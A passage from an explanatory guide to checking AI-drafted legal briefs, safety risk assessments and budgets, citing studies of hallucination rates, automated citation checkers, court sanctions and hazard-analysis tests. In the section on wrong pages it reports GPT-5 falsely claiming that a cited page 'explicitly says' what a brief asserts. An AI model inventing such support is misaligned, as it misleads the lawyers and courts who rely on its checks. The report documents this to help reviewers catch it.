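The first three checks take five minutes and find nothing wrong. The fourth finds that the quotation is missing a word, which changes the rule, and the fifth shows that the sentence is too broad even with the quotation corrected. The last adds two exceptions, which let prosecutors use an unwarned statement to challenge a defendant's own testimony and let police ask urgent questions about public safety before giving the warning.

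The seven checks take an hour per citation. For a brief with 30 citations, a paralegal could do the first four checks in three and a half hours, and a lawyer would need another ten hours to read the cited sources and confirm that they support the brief's claims. When several citations concern the same point, one search for contrary authority covers them all, which reduces the time per citation.

### How often models invent cases

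*Commit or Abstain?* cites a Princeton University test of eight ChatGPT generations. For that test, reported in *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected court filings that contained invented citations and derived from them 92 prompts that would produce similar documents. One prompt, for example, asks for an objection to a recommendation that the court deny a plaintiff a fee waiver. They gave the prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and in Westlaw, a subscription database. A citation counted as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case name and the reference belonged to different cases.

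The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-4o's rate and an 87% chance at GPT-5.1's.

Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less well known. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations each, while the median case cited by one GPT-4o release had 105. Obscure cases take longer to verify because fewer free databases hold them and fewer lawyers know them.

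These rates exclude citations to real cases that don't support the draft, so the full error rate was higher. But OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and the Stanford re-test suggests that newer models invent less. The Princeton figures are less useful for estimating how often a current chatbot invents cases than for showing that a newer model can be worse than an older one.

Legal research products retrieve real decisions before they answer, which reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate error. Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found that leading commercial tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. They also counted answers as hallucinations when the cited sources didn't support them, so their rates aren't comparable with the Princeton rates. They first released the results in 2024, and the products have changed since.

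A more recent test by Harvey, a legal AI company, suggests that some errors are now in the substance of the argument. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Checking that the cited cases exist would not catch these errors.

### How well software finds bad citations

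Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI systems can do the checking, using a set of 1,300 short texts they built. Of these, 1,000 were excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were statements by language models about what a case had decided. The researchers checked these in Westlaw and found that only 42 were right. The full set has 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with an error.

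Five models worked through 390 of the texts as agents. Each had up to 30 steps per text to look up citations, open and search the cited decisions, and search the web. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares three of the six systems.

| Measure | GPT-5 (August 2025 version) | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
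| Nonexistent citations found | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched case names found | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong pages found | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content found | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| **All errors found (detection rate)** | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| **Flags that were real errors (precision)** | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |
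| **F1** | 55.0% | 68.8% | 27.0% |

The 3.6% for Claude Code has an implausibly wide margin of error, but it fits the system's overall detection rate. Tools made a large difference, and without them GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors.

The perfect scores for nonexistent citations are probably higher than they would be on real chatbot output. The researchers made up those citations using case series that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". The citations chatbots invent usually name a real series, which makes them harder to detect.

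GPT-5's precision means that 59 of every 100 flags were false alarms. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would spend almost ten hours on them. Precision would be even lower on real briefs, because they usually contain fewer errors than the test, in which about a quarter of the citations had one. In a brief with 40 citations, two of them wrong, GPT-5 would find 1.7 of the errors on average and raise about 15 false alarms, assuming the test's rate of false alarms per correct citation. Those false alarms would take two and a half hours to check. Claude Code would find 1.3 errors and raise two or three false alarms. GPT-5 therefore suits filings where a missed error would have serious consequences, and Claude Code suits a first pass over routine drafts if someone checks the page numbers separately.

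Many false alarms come from gaps in the free database. About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, mostly ones that use Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. The test texts included 132 such citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed 40 of the rest from other sources, such as court dockets or later decisions that cited the same case. Checking the remainder may require a paid database, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers charge up to $100 per query.

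Long documents are a further problem. GPT-5 used up its 30 steps on 29.5% of the texts, although half of the texts had no more than two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. However, GPT-5's flags led the researchers to more than ten typing errors in the original, human-written briefs, including misspelled case names and wrong volume numbers.

### Why models accept the wrong page

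Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on page numbers to missing data, since a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because when Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page in *Is this Citation on Point?*, they still accepted many wrong pages.

Verma took about 2,750 real citations from court opinions and briefs, altered some of them, and tested whether 14 model configurations could flag the errors. When the citation pointed to an unrelated case, the models flagged 93% to 100% of the errors. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they flagged 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Some of the citations they failed to flag may not have been wrong, because legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

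In one example, a brief quoted a court as saying that judges must read statements "in context". GPT-5 was given a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City, but it accepted the citation and wrongly stated that the page "explicitly says" something similar. GPT-5 invented a justification of this kind for about two thirds of the errors it missed. When it missed an error in a draft that contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have exposed those cases in seconds, so a reviewer should run one before asking a model.

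Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and to reject pages that merely covered the same topic. This is how four of the newer models did on court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages flagged, basic prompt | Correct citations flagged, basic prompt | Wrong pages flagged, stricter prompt | Correct citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
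| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

If five of 100 citations had a wrong page, GPT-5.4 with the stricter prompt would find about one more of them than Claude Opus 4.6, and would raise about 14 more false alarms.

Models do much better when the draft contradicts the decision outright. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) made 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. Half of the claims contradicted the decision, a quarter were accurate, and a quarter added something the decision did not mention. Seven models checked the claims against the full decisions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview got 97% right, and only Llama 3.3 70B fell below 90%. The researchers had also used the Gemini model to prepare the data, which may have helped its score.

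Together, the models approved 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not mention, compared with 4.3% of those it contradicted. They did worst on claims that the court had relied on a precedent that appears nowhere in the decision. Llama approved or mislabelled three quarters of these.

Verification is difficult partly because a claim can be true in general and still be missing from the decision. One claim described an appeal as concerning "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law, which does cover that offence. Most models accepted the claim, and a lawyer might reasonably accept it too. Accepting such claims is dangerous when a draft credits a court with a rule that it never stated, because a judge who reads the case will not find the rule there.

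A model can screen a draft for claims that contradict its sources. A person should check pinpoint citations and claims about what a court relied on by finding the relevant sentence in the decision and marking it.

### What lawyers must check

Lawyers had to verify their citations long before chatbots existed. In the United States, the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require competence (rule 1.1) and candour towards the court (rule 3.3). Verma cites both rules as the basis of the duty to confirm that a source supports the claim. Rule 3.3 also requires a lawyer to disclose a binding decision that directly contradicts the client's case if the other side has not done so, so searching for contrary authority is partly a legal obligation. The association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI. Under the opinion,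 the amount of checking can vary with the tool and the task, but the lawyer remains responsible for the result.

The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) amended its rule 2.515, effective 15 June 2026, so that anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers both attorneys and people without a lawyer. After giving the signer a chance to respond, a court can issue a reprimand, order payment of costs, strike the document or dismiss the case. New York has also been changing its rules, according to the NY Daily Record (2026).

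Florida's rule applies whether or not the signer used AI. Several local courts had required filers to disclose AI use, but the Supreme Court barred them from doing so. This approach is sensible, since an invented case does the same harm whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. It is less clear whether the rule's wording covers a real case that the draft misdescribes. A court could decide that such a case is not "accurately cited", and the older duty of candour applies either way.

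The duty can also extend to an opponent's work. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer over fabricated citations but awarded the other side nothing because its lawyers had not pointed out the fabrications. Checking an opponent's brief can therefore protect the client by exposing a bad argument and preserving a claim for costs.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the leading ruling in England and Wales, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research by someone else, such as a trainee. The court listed its possible responses to a breach, from a public admonition and costs orders to referral to a regulator and, in the worst cases, to the police. The codes of conduct for solicitors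 and barristers also forbid misleading the court.

A lawyer can breach this duty without opening a chatbot. In November 2026, two High Court judges criticised a senior prosecutor's "unsatisfactory" explanation of how she came to cite a non-existent case. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that traces the citation to an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Firms that regulate only the use of chatbots will miss AI responses in search results.

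### What the count of court cases measures

The best-known record of failed checks is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports more than 800 involving licensed lawyers.

The number of cases in the database is weak evidence of how often chatbots or lawyers make mistakes. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally includes a case only when a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent or judge must first notice the error, the court must then discuss it in a decision, and the decision must reach Charlotin. To calculate an error rate, we would need to know how many errors never reach the database and how many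 filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, and nobody knows either number. Invented cases are also easier to notice than misdescribed ones, so the database probably undercounts misdescribed cases most.

Access to records affects the count too. Vaquill counted 1,492 United States cases among the 2,184 listed in the database in October 2026. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is strongest there because court information is easier to get. Counts for Britain vary with the definition. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

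Trends in filings with invented citations also need caution. Liu and colleagues described steady growth, but Charlotin's quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, which is consistent with the Stanford re-test. However, courts may also have stopped writing about minor incidents, and recent cases take time to reach the database.

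### Two failures in 2026

*Leiske v. Kidd* shows how a lawyer can correct a quotation and leave the error in place. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's order, the defendants reported fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in it. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and had not verified the citations. He then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He insisted that the authorities were real, and Brinsa agrees that they were.

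Those authorities were real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed the error. Only someone who read the decisions could have found that the brief misstated their contents. The lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and had assigned the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal, but neither his expertise nor this division of labour prevented the error. The court ordered him to explain himself in July and issued an opinion on sanctions in November, almost ten months after the original brief.

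Delegated checking failed in a Pennsylvania case too. A senior lawyer did not read the cases cited in a memorandum by an attorney she supervised, and the local co-counsel she asked to sign and file it did not check the citations either. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held both the senior lawyer and the co-counsel responsible. A signer who relies on someone else's check should at least see the marked passages and open a few of the decisions.

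Penalties vary widely. In Delaware, Judge Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who recognised the gravity of his mistake, but warned him that another mistake could bring sanctions. In Massachusetts, a federal judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A penalty of that size would pay for many hours of checking, and it does not include lost clients, damaged reputations or the time spent answering the court.

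Failing to verify citations can also harm the client. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a criminal appeal brief cited two nonexistent cases. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. She denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court did not determine where the cases came from, but held that the duty to verify applies whether or not AI was used. Looking up both citations in a free database would have taken her a few minutes.

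## Verifying risk assessments and safety procedures

The most dangerous fault in a chatbot's risk assessment may be a hazard it leaves out, such as the fragile skylights in the roof plan. To find a missing hazard, the reviewer needs a list of hazards that did not come from the chatbot.

*Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* (May 2026) applied this idea to sedation for medical procedures, comparing answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot with a checklist of essential safety information. On average, the answers left out 75% of the items, from 69% for Gemini to 81% for ChatGPT. They often omitted fasting beforehand, breathing support and the warning signs that call for medical attention. The 75% may overstate the danger, because an answer to a narrow question may reasonably leave out part of a checklist.

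### A procedure for finding missing hazards

Employers in Great Britain must get help with safety from a competent person. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, describes this person as someone with enough training and experience or knowledge to assist properly. *AI and health and safety*, an article by the law firm Ashfords, concludes that this person may use technology but that technology can't replace them.

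For the factory roof, the competent person would be someone who has managed similar roof work. The hours below are illustrative.

| Step | Who does it | What it can reveal | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the hazards before reading the draft | Competent person | Hazards the chatbot may have missed | 1 |
| 2. Compare the two lists | Competent person | Gaps in either list | 0.5 |
| 3. Check limits and controls against regulations and manufacturers' data | Competent person, with an engineer for load calculations | Wrong figures, weak controls, invented sources | 2 |
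| 4. Inspect the site | Competent person and someone who knows the building | Painted-over skylights, nearby power lines | 4 |
| 5. Walk through the steps | Competent person and three roofers | Steps that are impossible or that people will skip | 4 |
| 6. Sign off the final version | Manager in charge of the work | Controls that nobody has agreed to provide | 0.5 |

At £50 an hour, the 12 hours cost £600. The inspection and the walk-through take eight of those hours, and the contractor would need both even without a chatbot, so the chatbot can save time only on the desk work.

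In step 3, the reviewer should use the data sheet for the exact machine or chemical and open every regulation the draft cites, because a sensible control can come with a false reference. In *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, a safety chatbot answered seven test questions. Its suggestions were clinically plausible, such as an alert about a pacemaker in the patient's electronic record, but all seven answers contained hallucinations, most often wrong or overly specific references to sections of a guideline.

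Checking each limit separately may miss dangerous combinations. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave sensor readings to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models almost always spotted a single reading above its limit, but generally gave no warning when several readings were high and each was still under its own limit. Newer models may do better, but the competent person should still ask which conditions are dangerous in combination.

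The reviewer should also ask whether a stronger control could replace the one in the draft. Safety professionals prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they guard against it, and they rely on warnings and training only when neither is possible. If a draft tells roofers to take care near skylights, for example, the reviewer should ask for covers or guardrails. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested models on hazard and operability studies, in which a team asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature in a plant differed from its intended value. Only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid, and the safeguards they proposed relied heavily on procedures.

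### Why the reviewer's list comes first

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reading an AI's hazard list makes people worse at finding what it lacks. They think within its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries and doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the review. Siddique's model of a person reviewing an AI's list can be written as

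share of hazards found = A + (1 − A) × k × H

Siddique assumes that the AI finds 65% of the risks, that a person working alone would find 85%, and that the person keeps about 10% of that ability after reading the AI's list. Together they would find 68%, less than the person would find alone. If the person makes a list first and the AI then looks for gaps, they would find 90% in this model.

These percentages are illustrative, and a k of 10% seems pessimistic. But with the same values for A and H, reviewing a draft is as effective as working alone only if k is at least 67%. Siddique reports that there is no standard method for measuring such effects. Writing the list first is still worthwhile, because it adds little work and the person has to think through the hazards anyway. The overlap between two independent lists can also help estimate how many hazards both missed.

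Even then, some hazards may be on neither list. Siddique points out that some failure modes become known only through accidents, often years after the design decisions.

### A risk assessment for the wrong laboratory

In 2025, staff at the University of Cambridge's Department of Chemical Engineering and Biotechnology (CEB) asked ChatGPT for a risk assessment of a simple experiment with hydrochloric acid, which can damage skin and other tissue. They gave it no other context, according to CEB's *Why AI can’t write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025). ChatGPT wrote the assessment for a secondary school, giving the location as "School Science Laboratory" and advising that the acid be disposed of under school or local guidelines for chemical waste.

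Jessica Fitzgibbon, the department's safety manager, objected that the assessment was not specific, "and a risk assessment has to be". Fitzgibbon also said that a chatbot could not assess the department's own research, because nobody has done that work before.

The test was hard on ChatGPT, since nobody had told it where the experiment would take place. A better prompt would probably have corrected the location and the advice on waste. It would not have supplied facts that the person writing it didn't know or forgot to mention. To complete the assessment, a reviewer would have to establish:

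- the concentration and volume of the acid
- what it will be near or mixed with
- whether the fume cupboard works
- where the nearest eyewash is
- which waste container the laboratory uses for acid

Someone has to go into the laboratory to answer most of these questions.

The problem goes beyond one badly specified prompt. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, and concluded that the models were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

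### Checking a failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) gives the reviewer a more systematic way to look for gaps. A team divides a product into parts, or a process into steps, and asks how each could fail, why, and what would happen. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice). It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and the failures with the highest numbers are the first to deal with.

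This is how a reviewer could check one made-up entry from the roof job:

| Part of the entry | Chatbot's draft | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Sling that lifts the roof panels | Equipment list and lifting plan |
| Failure mode | Sling breaks | Manufacturer's instructions and accident reports |
| Cause | Worn webbing | Inspection records |
| Effect | Panels fall on someone | Who works or walks below |
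| Severity | 9 | The team's scoring scale |
| Occurrence | 3 | Records of past failures |
| Detection | 4 | How and when someone inspects the sling |
| Risk priority number | 108 | 9 × 3 × 4 |

The equipment list is the most useful of these sources for finding omissions. Every item on it should have at least one entry in the analysis, so a missing item is easy to see. The reviewer still has to check whether each item could fail in ways the analysis doesn't list.

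In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 4 November 2023 using six products with a history of recalls, including fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds. For each product, they used six prompts in turn, asking for the ways it could fail or injure someone, a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table, measures to reduce the risks, and guidance for designers, users and regulators. Thirteen product safety professionals then completed 24 assessments of the output for five of the products.

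The experts rated the list of failures good or better for completeness in 79% of the assessments and for accuracy in 71%. They rated the numerical scores lower, with about 54% of ratings poor or fair for severity, 70% for likelihood and 65% for detection.

Their comments described serious errors. The fire extinguisher analysis left out the pressure vessel, which is critical enough to need regular third-party inspection. ChatGPT also confused failures with their causes and didn't refer to safety standards unless asked. Some of its advice was absurd, such as providing fire extinguishers wherever people use dry-erase markers.

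The 79% is not a detection rate, because the experts rated completeness after reading ChatGPT's list and may have overlooked other gaps for the reasons Siddique gives. Comparing that list with a simple parts list would have exposed the missing pressure vessel.

Collier and colleagues also ran the prompts on ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each produced some useful ideas that the others lacked, but none covered everything. Using several chatbots can therefore lengthen the list of hazards, though the researchers found combining the results by hand very laborious.

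### Later tests of hazards and risk scores

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) is a hospital study of software that plans radiation treatment for cancer patients. Expert analyses had already identified hundreds of possible failures. Team members then used ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models to look for more, and the models produced 190 suggestions.

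The team discarded 111 of the 190 suggestions as duplicates, irrelevant or not meaningful. The other 79 were new, and three of them counted as high risk. In the most serious one, staff skip a manual quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it. Finding three serious risks that earlier analyses had missed may well justify reviewing all the suggestions, but the study can't show how many risks both the experts and the models missed.

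The models' scores were a poor guide to priorities. Their risk priority numbers averaged 110, compared with 36 for the experts, because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect.

Models can also underrate risks. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 cases from the car industry, all involving a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe the danger and rate it by how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and whether the driver could avoid harm.

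The models were good at identifying who was at risk but often left out circumstances that affect the danger. For example, one model described a downhill road only as "straight" and didn't mention that the car in front was 33 metres away. The best macro-F1 for the final risk class was only 0.261. A few simple rules based on who was in the car and how close the other road user was were better for judging whether the driver could avoid harm than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

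Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering made them underrate risk much more often. Of the cases that experts had placed in a class with special safety requirements, the models wrongly placed 41.0% in the class without them, up from 14.9% when they weren't asked to explain. A persuasive explanation is therefore not a reason to accept a low rating.

Because these errors run in opposite directions, a reviewer can't correct a chatbot's scores by a fixed amount. It is safer for the team to score each failure without looking at the chatbot's numbers, as the experts in the radiation study did.

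### Checking a systems-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can also happen when every part works as intended. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for unsafe interactions between people, machines and software. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work and what feedback they receive.
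3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action or otherwise lead to the hazard.

On the roof job, a signaller might tell the crane operator to lift while a roofer, out of sight, is still attaching the load. The crane, the radio and the operator all work properly, but the roofer is injured. An FMEA that covers only broken equipment would miss this accident.

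A chatbot can help with steps 3 and 4, which produce a lot of text. A system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios to consider. The competent person should check the diagram from step 2 with the people who do the work. If the diagram leaves out a forklift driver who shares the yard with the crane, the later steps may omit the forklift too.

The method takes considerable staff time. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, four medical physicists led the analysis of a radiotherapy system, working with a hospital team of mainly two physicists and two radiation therapists. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

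### What the STPA tests measured

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked for 50 unsafe control actions. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of them correct and useful, six correct but useless and five incorrect. They also judged 49 of 50 accident scenarios correct and useful.

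The result for the scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The prompt included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the scenarios were about those hazards rather than the brakes. The reviewers counted one as correct and useful even though it described a satellite that could not collect scientific data. The example came from a published handbook, which GPT-4o may have been trained on. Most importantly, the reviewers judged only what GPT-4o wrote, and nobody measured how many unsafe actions it missed.

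In a separate test, GPT-4o had to identify which hazards could lead to which losses in five systems from the handbook. It found every link the handbook listed and proposed others, some of which were right. For example, it linked unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient to physical injury of a non-patient, which the handbook had not done. An expert analysis can therefore be incomplete even when a model reproduces all of it.

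*Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* reports that GPT-4.1, with retrieval and a structured database, found 92% of hazards. This figure warrants caution because a detection rate can count only hazards that the researchers already know about.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes omissions less likely in step 3. For every control action, the tool creates a slot for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model also draws up the list of controllers and their actions, so if it leaves out the forklift driver, the tool creates no slots for that driver's actions. With models from five suppliers, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, but even the longest list could be incomplete.

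Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 principles that the researchers had set for its analyses, while a weaker pair of models recovered 12. The choice of model therefore matters, but this test again compared the output with an existing list.

### What regulators and practitioners say

HSE holds that existing health and safety law applies whatever technology an employer uses. It says that those who create a risk are best placed to control it, and that any use of AI that affects safety at work needs a risk assessment. By that reasoning, an employer who has a chatbot draft safety procedures should assess what could go wrong with the drafting.

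*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 examples of AI use from HSE staff and an anonymous survey that ran from August to November 2024. About a quarter involved generating safety documents. Respondents worried that staff would rely too much on AI and lose their skills, and that AI would miss hazards. Their safeguards included mandatory human approval and independent audits.

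The survey recruited mainly through LinkedIn, so it can't show what share of employers use AI, and it doesn't measure accuracy. One respondent said that GPT-4 produced safety documents with over 90% accuracy, but the database entry lists no method of assurance. The figure means little unless we know whether missing hazards counted as errors. The organisation had managers review the documents and didn't use the model for high-risk work.

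Lucian D'Arco manages safety for 700 workers at the contractor Zauner Anlagentechnik in Norway. In *AI* (2025), published by the health and safety examination body NEBOSH, he says that reviewing long risk assessments and method statements used to take him hours and that AI assistants now do it in a fraction of the time. This is his own estimate, and he uses the assistants to review documents, not to write them. He also describes sending a document back when the assistant has not reviewed the hot work properly. To notice that, he has to know what the document contains, so he can't hand over all of the reading. David Towlson, a director at NEBOSH, warns in the same article that AI can miss things and that managers remain accountable for checking it.

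Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, argues in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that a single request to a chatbot to list hazards does not suit safety engineering, and that a sufficiently complete list usually takes expert workshops and several rounds of review.

Alexander (2026) argues in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* that hazard analysis is valuable mainly because it teaches people about the system, and that nobody can tell from the finished document how much they learned. If he is right, even an accurate AI-written assessment could leave a crew less prepared than one they had worked out themselves. The contractor can reduce this risk by having the crew identify the hazards and choose the controls, then using the chatbot to look for gaps and format the document.

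## Verifying budgets and financial models

A budget can add up correctly and still omit a large cost. A reviewer who checks only the listed items will miss the omission, as with the hazard list that left out the skylights. Omissions are easier to find in a budget, though, because most organisations can compare it with last year's accounts.

Software can check a budget's arithmetic at almost no cost. Checking the forecasts takes a reviewer with time and knowledge of the business, who can judge only whether they are reasonable.

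### Seven checks in order

1. **Trace the inputs.** Compare each salary, price and quantity with a contract, an invoice or the ledger, which is the organisation's record of its transactions.
2. **Check units, signs and periods.** A £5,000 rebate entered as a cost makes the total £10,000 too high, and a monthly rent entered as an annual one leaves out eleven months.
3. **Recalculate independently.** Work out the total again from the inputs without copying the chatbot's formulas.
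4. **Reconcile to control totals.** A control total is a figure from a separate record that the budget should match, such as the payroll department's total for salaries.
5. **Compare with last year.** Use actual spending, go line by line and explain every large change.
6. **Test the assumptions.** Vary each uncertain figure within a plausible range and see how far the total moves.
7. **Look for missing costs.** Work through lists that did not come from the chatbot, such as the accounts in the ledger, current contracts and plans for the coming year.

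Tracing comes first because a reviewer who discovers a wrong salary at the end has to repeat the later checks.

### A budget that adds up but is too low

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to budget for an office with twelve posts at £48,000 each, a 3% pay rise, rent of £120,000 and supplies of £45,000. The chatbot answers:

> Pay: 12 × £48,000 × 1.03 = £593,280
>
> Total: £593,280 + £120,000 + £45,000 = £758,280

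The budget adds up correctly but leaves out employer costs such as pension contributions and payroll taxes. At 25% of pay, these come to £148,320, so the office will cost £906,600. The results and times below are illustrative.

| Check | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trace inputs | Salaries match the employment contracts, rent matches the lease and supplies match a quotation | 30 |
| Units, signs and periods | Every figure is an annual cost, and the pay rise starts on the first day of the year | 5 |
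| Recalculate | £758,280, as stated | 2 |
| Reconcile | Pay matches the payroll department's figure for gross pay | 10 |
| Compare with last year | The total is 14% below last year's spending | 10 |
| Test assumptions | A vacant post would change the total more than a slightly higher pay rise | 20 |
| Missing costs | The ledger has an account for employer costs and the budget does not | 15 |

The budget passes the first four checks, which take 47 minutes. The comparison with last year then exposes the gap:

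| Line | Last year's spending | Chatbot's budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £576,000 | £593,280 | +3.0% |
| Employer costs | £144,000 | None | −100% |
| Rent | £120,000 | £120,000 | 0% |
| Supplies | £44,000 | £45,000 | +2.3% |
| **Total** | £884,000 | £758,280 | −14.2% |

Comparing only the totals would be risky, because growth elsewhere can hide an omission. If the office were also adding three posts, the chatbot's total would be £906,600, only 2.6% above last year. That would look normal, although the budget would now be missing £185,400.

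The choice of control total also matters. The payroll department's figure for gross pay matched the faulty budget because both excluded employer costs. Comparing the budget with the department's figure for total employment costs, £741,600, would have exposed the gap one step earlier.

To find missing costs, the reviewer should compare the budget with last year's actual spending rather than last year's budget, which may contain the same omission. Last year's spending won't include costs that are new this year, such as a software licence or an office move, so the reviewer has to ask the people planning those changes.

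Testing the assumptions shows which ones need more checking. Each extra percentage point on the pay rise adds £7,200, including employer costs, while leaving one post vacant for six months saves £30,900. The manager should therefore ask how quickly the office fills vacancies before debating whether the rise will be 3% or 4%.

### Inspecting the spreadsheet

A calculator is enough to check a four-line budget. A financial model, which projects a company's income, costs and cash over several years, can contain thousands of linked cells, and a correct total on the front page is little evidence that those cells are right. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives a checklist for AI-built models in *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026). The table lists some of the faults on the checklist, each with a simple test.

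| Fault | Why it matters | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sheets, rows or columns | The reviewer can't see part of the calculation | Unhide everything before starting |
| Numbers typed inside formulas | The model doesn't update properly | Change an assumption, such as the pay rise, and see whether the total moves |
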